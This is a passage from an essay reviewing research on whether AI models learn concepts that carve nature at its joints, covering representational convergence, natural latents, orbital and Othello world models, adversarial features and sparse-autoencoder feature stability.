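Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when researchers measure the models' ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues partly disagree in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). Using pictures with careful, detailed captions, they found a correlation of 0.66 between 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their similarity to a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 after another model cut the captions to about a tenth of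 their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) likewise reports that correcting for noise in captions changes which models seem most aligned.

Herbst and colleagues show that the trend holds for newer models, but they used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their scores also measure agreement about broad categories. Many divisions that matter to science are finer. For example, a vision model and a language model could agree perfectly about bracelets and brooches even if neither separated nephrite from jadeite.

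### Translating without a dictionary

If two representations have the same shape, it should be possible to translate between them without knowing which points correspond, much as one could line up two unlabelled maps of a country by matching the pattern of towns. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with models that represent passages of text. They trained a translator on a million passages represented by one model and a million different passages represented by another, so it had no matching pairs to learn from. The translator had to produce points that looked typical of the target model, preserve the distances between points, and return each point to roughly where it started when translating it back.

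They then translated new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the target model was the right one. Among five text models, it was right between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. Three of the models were built on the same underlying network and matched almost perfectly without translation, so success among those three means little. The results for models built on different networks are more striking, because the untranslated points almost never matched, while the translated ones matched at least 82 per cent of the time.

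The method did less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, success ranged from 1 to 100 per cent depending on the pair of models. When one model was CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions, success ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. The successful translations are good evidence that text models share a detailed structure, whereas a score of 0.16 is not. But the text models all learned from human writing, so the shared structure might be a feature of human language.

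### When two predictors must share a variable

A theorem might explain, without relying on any particular models, why learners would converge. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden, or "latent", variable, but they may use different ones. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable can be worked out from Bob's.

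Suppose a jeweller cuts a stone in two. Both halves are green or both are blue, and each has its own random scratches. Let X₁ and X₂ be the colour and scratches of the two halves. Alice's variable Λ is the colour of the stone, and it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither half gives any more information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either half is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

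Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's meets at least the first condition, Bob's variable always determines Alice's. Roughly, Bob's variable has to contain everything the two halves have in common, and that includes the colour.

This guarantee also requires the redundancy condition. Bob could use a complete description of the first half as his variable, since anyone who has it learns nothing more about the first half from the second. Bob must therefore be able to work out Alice's variable from the first half alone. By the same reasoning, he must also be able to work it out from the second half alone.

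Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any fair-sized portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about those of another some distance away. The theorem's conditions hold only approximately here, but it allows for small errors. In another example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Each batch nearly always shows whether the coin favors heads or tails. The uncertainty that remains after seeing one batch averages 0.058 bits, and the theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would be uncertain about the first batch's result by at most about 0.12 bits.

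This is a more precise reason to expect shared concepts than the claim that good models think alike, and it also excludes some gerrymandered concepts. Suppose Bob's variable were only whether the stone is grue. If he didn't know when people would first observe the stone, he couldn't tell its colour, and he could still learn about one half by seeing that the other half was green. Grue therefore fails the mediation condition.

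But Bob could use two facts instead, whether the stone is grue and whether people observe it before 3000. Together these determine its colour, which satisfies the theorem. The theorem guarantees that Alice can work out whether the stone is green from what Bob represents, but not that Bob has a simple concept of green. So it helps at most with the weak version of Sider's thesis, which concerns what people believe rather than which concepts they think with.

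The theorem also has demanding conditions. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one division over another. The boxes of eggs and cubes raised the same problem of choosing features. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem is also about ideal reasoners, so it can't show that a particular AI model has the variable.

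### Human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than forty language models with people, using psychological studies from the 1970s in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit. A standard program sorted each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. The match between clusters and categories, scored from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), averaged about 0.45 for the representations of single words and about 0.55 for each model's best layer.

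Models matched people much less well on how typical an item is of its category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether each model's point for "robin" was also closer to its point for "bird" than its point for "penguin" was. The correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2 for most models. This is only one way to measure typicality, and the study left out closed models such as GPT-5, whose internal numbers researchers couldn't inspect.

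Model size made little difference. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters had one of the best matches, 0.60, though some of the other models had up to 72 billion. Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method that learns from which words appear near each other, did about as well as the modern models. This suggests that much of the match comes from the way people use words. A model could learn from text that "chair" and "table" occur in similar sentences without learning anything about furniture beyond what people had already put into the text.

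A model that matched the human ratings perfectly would still disagree with science in some cases. People rated the bat as an atypical bird, and squash as a worse example of a fruit than an orange. Zoologists don't count bats as birds, and botanists consider a squash as much a fruit as an orange.

Researchers can also deliberately make a model group things as people do, which is the aim of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). This may make vision models more useful, but the model's agreement with people is then no longer independent evidence for the categories they share.

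### Species and the tree of life

Biology offers a better comparison, because biologists group species by descent, and related species needn't look alike. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained only to tell species apart in pictures. Even so, the model's representations of Darwin's finches line up by beak size.

Species labels alone don't obviously explain this ordering, so the model seems to have learned a real biological pattern. But beak size is visible in a photograph and is related to diet. Two finches can have similar beaks because they eat similar seeds rather than because they are close relatives. So the ordering matches the finches' ecology, which may not be the same as matching their evolutionary tree.

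When a model does match the evolutionary tree, the labels used in training may be the reason. *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024) tests this with models that generate pictures of species. It compares the distances between species in each model's representation space with their evolutionary distances.

| What the model received about each species | Match with evolutionary distances |
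|---|---|
| An arbitrary class label | None |
| The scientific name | Partial |
| Its place in the evolutionary tree | Close |

Scientific names help because they contain some taxonomy, so a model trained on them can recover part of the tree from the names themselves. For example, the names *Lepomis gulosus* and *Lepomis macrochirus* show that the two fish belong to the same genus. But names don't show which genera are related, and the model that received only names couldn't represent those relationships.

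DNA doesn't come with this clue. Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes from across the tree of life, and *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) reports that simple statistical tools can predict the effects of genetic variants from the model's representations. That shows the representations contain biological information, but a model could predict such effects without arranging species by descent. To test whether Evo 2 arranges them this way, one would have to compare the distances between species in its representations with their evolutionary distances, then rule out simpler explanations for any match, such as similar proportions of the four DNA letters.

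*Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) uses this kind of design with other sequence models. It builds trees from the distances between sequences absent from the training data and compares them with a known tree. A close match couldn't come from species names or memorising the sequences. But biologists also infer the evolutionary tree largely from sequences, so for real species a match would mean that two methods agree about the same kind of evidence.

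### From agreement to joints

Models might agree because of something they have in common other than the world. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence, as it is when witnesses have talked to each other beforehand.

AI models may represent things similarly because they are built alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random settings score 0.864 for similarity on CKA, while trained ones score 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated for large models, so part of the 0.864 may be an artefact. Still, a high score between two language models isn't enough to show that they have learned the same thing. Similar construction is a weaker explanation when one model receives pictures and the other receives text, because without training they would be unlikely to both place a blackbird near a flamingo.

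Shared data are harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling rules out chance, and Jha and colleagues used different passages for the two sides of each translation, but neither method removes the influence of the people who wrote the texts and took the pictures. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce the broad agreement they found. If most people who write captions distinguish bracelets from brooches, models will learn to do so whether or not the distinction reflects a joint in nature.

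Models of matter might avoid this problem, because molecules don't depend on what people say about them. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, some trained on the positions of atoms in space and others on strings of letters that record which atoms are bonded together. The two kinds represented small molecules in substantially similar ways. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model.

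This is probably the best evidence for the realist so far, since accuracy and agreement increase together in a subject where the answers don't depend on opinion. But chemists had already divided the inputs into atoms and elements, so the models could not discover those joints for themselves. The models' similarity also depended heavily on their training data. On familiar kinds of material, models with different designs trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design trained on different data.

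Edamadaka and colleagues also found agreement without accuracy. When they gave the models molecules unlike those in most of their training data, nearly all of the models did badly, and yet their representations contained almost the same information. They had all lost the same details. Anyone who inferred joints from agreement alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion from these molecules, so agreement needs support from accurate predictions. (Even then, a model may predict well without the concepts a scientist would expect.)

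A philosophical difficulty would remain even if the models had nothing in common but the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about, because of the disjunction problem. Suppose a region of a model's space contains all the tigers and a few striped deckchairs. It might represent tigers, with some mistakes, or it might represent "tiger or striped deckchair", with no mistakes. If a second model has exactly the same region, the similarity score will be perfect, but it won't show which of the two the region represents.

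Grue makes the difficulty worse because every green thing in today's training data is also grue, so a region containing them all fits both concepts. The models would probably treat an emerald first observed in 3001 like today's green ones. But an image model's input records colours and usually not when a thing was first observed, and its training favours simple patterns in that input. Goodman could say that the models agree about green because people who already thought in terms of green chose what data to give them.

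## AI models that predict well with the wrong concepts

The people who sort fluid into bred and rue are imaginary, but researchers can build something similar. A model whose outputs are nearly all correct but whose internal categories are odd is a real case of accuracy without fidelity, and we can measure what the model loses by using those categories. Planets are a good subject because Kepler and Newton predicted nearly the same orbits with different concepts. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, while Newton explained them by a force that also accounts for tides and cannonballs.

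### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The model learned to predict each planet's next position from earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of what it would be if one assumed the planets hadn't moved.

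They then tested which concepts the model falls back on when it learns something new. A few examples never settle how to treat other cases, so any learner needs a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another, which researchers call its inductive bias. Suppose you show someone three green stones and say that they are lucky. If she expects the next green stone to be lucky too, she is probably sorting by green. The test for the orbital model worked in a similar way:

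1. Decide what should matter. In Newtonian mechanics this is the "state" of a solar system, meaning its masses and the relative positions and velocities of its planets.
2. Invent 100 small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, with 100 examples of each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, which means training it a little further, and collect its answers for new orbits.
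4. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers, and orbits in different states get different ones.

This is close to a test for what Finocchiaro calls primitive concepts, the ones a thinker regularly uses instead of rival concepts. The model did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of solar systems. In the formulas below, *r* is the distance between the planet and its sun, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses.

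| Sample | Force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance, so they would give the same force if a planet were ten times further from its sun. The force they give also varies by less than a factor of two, whatever the masses. The method seems sound, because a simple program with access to the true states produced Newton's law in all five samples.

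### Whether the test destroyed the concept

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment without changing the trained model and looked for a fixed weighted sum of its internal numbers that would match the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, while the fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of 0.05. The same method reached only 0.45 when applied to the raw positions, so the higher correlation came partly from the model's processing. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and training on them had weakened the model's record of speed and distance.

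So the nonsensical formulas may reflect the fine-tuning more than the original model. But being able to read the force off the model's internal numbers doesn't show that the model uses it to predict orbits. Similarly, you could estimate the temperature from a shop's daily ice cream sales even if the shop keeps no record of the weather.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found what such a model may be using instead. They first corrected a flaw in the original design, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given neighbouring bins unrelated codes, so that the model had to learn which places were close together. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With only two, it needs something like this formula:

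next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and calculating the last one requires the force. With a hundred past positions, the model can fit an ellipse and follow it. Liu and colleagues measured how well they could read each kind of quantity from the model, where 1 is again a perfect match.

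| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

We can therefore still recover the force fairly well from a model organised around ellipses, and the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found is compatible with either organisation.

The ellipses may not be the wrong concept, either. They are a real pattern in how planets move, and the model that used them predicted long orbits more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model organised around force would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

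In an example from Yuan and Liu's *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026), an object circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. The force pulling it towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grow in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. Both laws produce the same circle, so even an endless, perfect recording of it wouldn't show which law is right, and a model trained only on the circle could predict it perfectly with the wrong one. The difference would appear if the object were released from rest at distance 2, where its acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can fit all the same observations but give different predictions about what would happen if someone intervened.

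### One skull, two networks

The orbital model's outputs eventually went wrong. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output as each other for every input. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from fifteen variants. A small network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. One line of breeding produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout, started it from random settings, and used gradient descent, the standard training method, to reduce its errors until it drew the same skull.

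Each neuron responds to every point of the picture, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and later layers build on it. Changing one setting can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures form a patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any setting distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because features that should vary separately change together.

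They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it answered 10 when adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got both right. It might have learned a single procedure for adding, or it might only have learned enough separate procedures to cover more cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

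The skull is a toy example, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always leads to fracture. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives evidence that it doesn't always. It reports that small transformers separate the independent parts of their data early in training, even when this makes their predictions worse. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a training penalty to push networks towards the regular patterns found in the bred networks.

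The two skull networks are the better test of whether joint-carving concepts have epistemic value beyond true belief, because neither network makes a mistake the other avoids. Dorr and Hawthorne would presumably compare them to two people who write the same number, one in binary and the other in decimal. The bred network is easier to adapt, but that is an advantage only when somebody changes it. If both networks only ever draw this skull, it is hard to say what is wrong with the one that is harder to adapt.

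### Patterns that people can't see

An older debate was about categories that predict well but mean nothing to people. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon by changing the picture in ways people could hardly see. Many regarded these "adversarial examples" as malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the classifiers were responding to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the correct label well but are easy to disrupt.

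As evidence, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on altered pictures. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog until a classifier labelled it a cat, though a person would still see a dog, and then use it as a training example of a cat. Networks trained only on such pictures still classified ordinary photographs well, so those networks must have learned something about real cats from pictures that look like dogs. When the researchers removed the non-robust features from the training data, the networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate.

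Unlike grue, which has never improved anyone's predictions, non-robust features support correct conclusions about photographs that the network hasn't seen. Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), asks whether these features are real patterns that people can't perceive or artefacts of the way the systems process images. A lens flare is an artefact of a camera. It is regular and shows roughly where the sun was, but nothing in the landscape corresponds to it. If non-robust features are like lens flares, scientists should learn to correct for them or use them with care. If they are real patterns, human concepts are the ones that fail to match the world, because they leave those patterns out.

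People may be able to perceive them to some extent. A longer treatment, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), describes experiments in which people guessed the labels a machine would give adversarial images and did better than chance on most of the images.

More recent work suggests that Buckner's question has no single answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network. Only the first kind could reveal a pattern in the world, and even that pattern might come from how people take photographs.

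### Features that change with the random seed

If we want to know whether a model's categories match the world, we first have to find its categories. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of "features", each of them a direction in the model's internal space, and rewrites every internal state **h** as a sum of a few of them:

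**h** ≈ *z*₁**e**₁ + *z*₂**e**₂ + … + *z*ₙ**e**ₙ

Here **e**₁ to **e**ₙ are the features, and most of the amounts *z* are zero for any given input. For example, one feature might be active mainly in sentences about birds. These features may seem to be the model's own joints.

If they were, running the tool twice on the same model should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, the number that determines the tool's starting settings. Only 30 per cent of the about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B appeared under different seeds. They conclude that the list is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

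Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features mattered much more to the model's predictions. They were also more likely to concern phrases and meanings, while the unstable ones often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

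The unstable features together covered much the same region of the model's space in each run, even though their individual directions differed, so they weren't just noise. Two surveyors could similarly map the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west, and nothing in the field determines which axes to use. The example of hot and Minnesotan weather raised this problem for closeness to the truth, and it also applies to the inside of a model. In these cases, the model's joint may be the whole region and not any one feature.

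Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that features change as the list gets longer, and Heap and colleagues (2025), who obtained plausible descriptions of features from transformers with random settings, which had learned nothing. So a sensible name is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Stability is better evidence, but even a perfectly stable feature would show only how the model divides its inputs. A model could have a stable feature for grue things, for example, even though that category does not carve nature at its joints.

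### Whether better concepts help with new tasks

Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one has concepts that better match nature's joints. If that model also does better when the task or the surroundings change, that supports the view that such concepts are instrumentally valuable.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on records of games of Othello, a board game. Each network's top choice for the next move was legal at least 99.2 per cent of the time. But when they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network seemed to group positions by the moves they allow, which works well for choosing a legal move but poorly for many other tasks. On the new task of judging whether black or white had more pieces, the five networks' accuracy ranged from 79 to 97 per cent.

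Equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly, and Vafa and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks' concepts. They scored each network on how well it treated identical boards alike and different boards differently, and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 with performance on three new tasks. But they omit the sign of each correlation. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from their published scores shows that they are the same size but negative, so networks with better scores did worse. An untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but even among the five trained networks, the one with the best score came last on all three tasks. Either the score is a poor measure of how well a network's concepts match the board, or matching the board helped less than they suggest.

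*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) also gives mixed results. It describes three versions of a language model fine-tuned to plan how to stack blocks. One was trained on plans made of random moves, one on random moves that explored more widely, and one on the best available moves. All three did almost perfectly with three to five blocks. The table shows how often each version ranked every legal move above every illegal one, and what happened with six blocks.

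| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | All legal moves ranked above illegal ones | Goals reached, 6 blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% |
| Random, exploring more widely | 99% | 36% | 53% |
| Best moves | 100% | 9% | 59% |

The version that best separated legal moves from illegal ones never reached a goal with six blocks. Yet 72 per cent of its plans contained no illegal move, the highest share of any version. What it learned about the rules therefore carried over to the harder problems, but planning evidently takes more than following the rules.

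*Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), a study of outdoor robots, is more encouraging for fidelity. It compares two models that predict what a robot will encounter next, one of which also received distance information during training. Ten steps ahead in familiar surroundings, the model with distance information scored slightly lower, 0.890 against 0.903. In unfamiliar surroundings it scored higher, 0.745 against 0.716, and its lead was larger twenty steps ahead, at 0.537 against 0.458. According to the paper, this score partly rewards representations that change slowly. Still, distance is a real feature of any landscape, and a model that represents it can rely on it when colours and textures change.

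Adversarial features provide some older evidence of the same kind. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) mention in *Discussion and Author Responses* that robust models, which don't depend on easily disrupted patterns, do well on other tasks.

Better concepts sometimes help, and how much they help depends on what changes. Ellipses may work better than forces for predicting a planet's path from a long, noisy record, but predicting what happens when a planet stops dead requires the concept of force. This fits the view that concepts that carve nature at its joints are valuable as a means to truth, though the support is less consistent than Mendeleev's predictions might suggest.

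None of these experiments could show that fidelity has final value, because they all evaluate concepts by what a model can do with them. Anyone who thinks the bred skull network is better even if nobody ever alters it has to rely on an intuition like Sider's about "bred" and "rue".

Philosophers also disagree about whether models have beliefs or concepts at all. Finocchiaro treats fidelity as a property of mental representations. If the orbital model has none, it is more like a printed tide table than a thinker with true beliefs and bad concepts. A tide table can be accurate to the minute without representing the moon's gravity, and nobody thinks this is an epistemic defect in the table. If the model does have beliefs, we still can't say how well its concepts match the world until we know whether those beliefs are about ellipses, forces or something no physicist has named.
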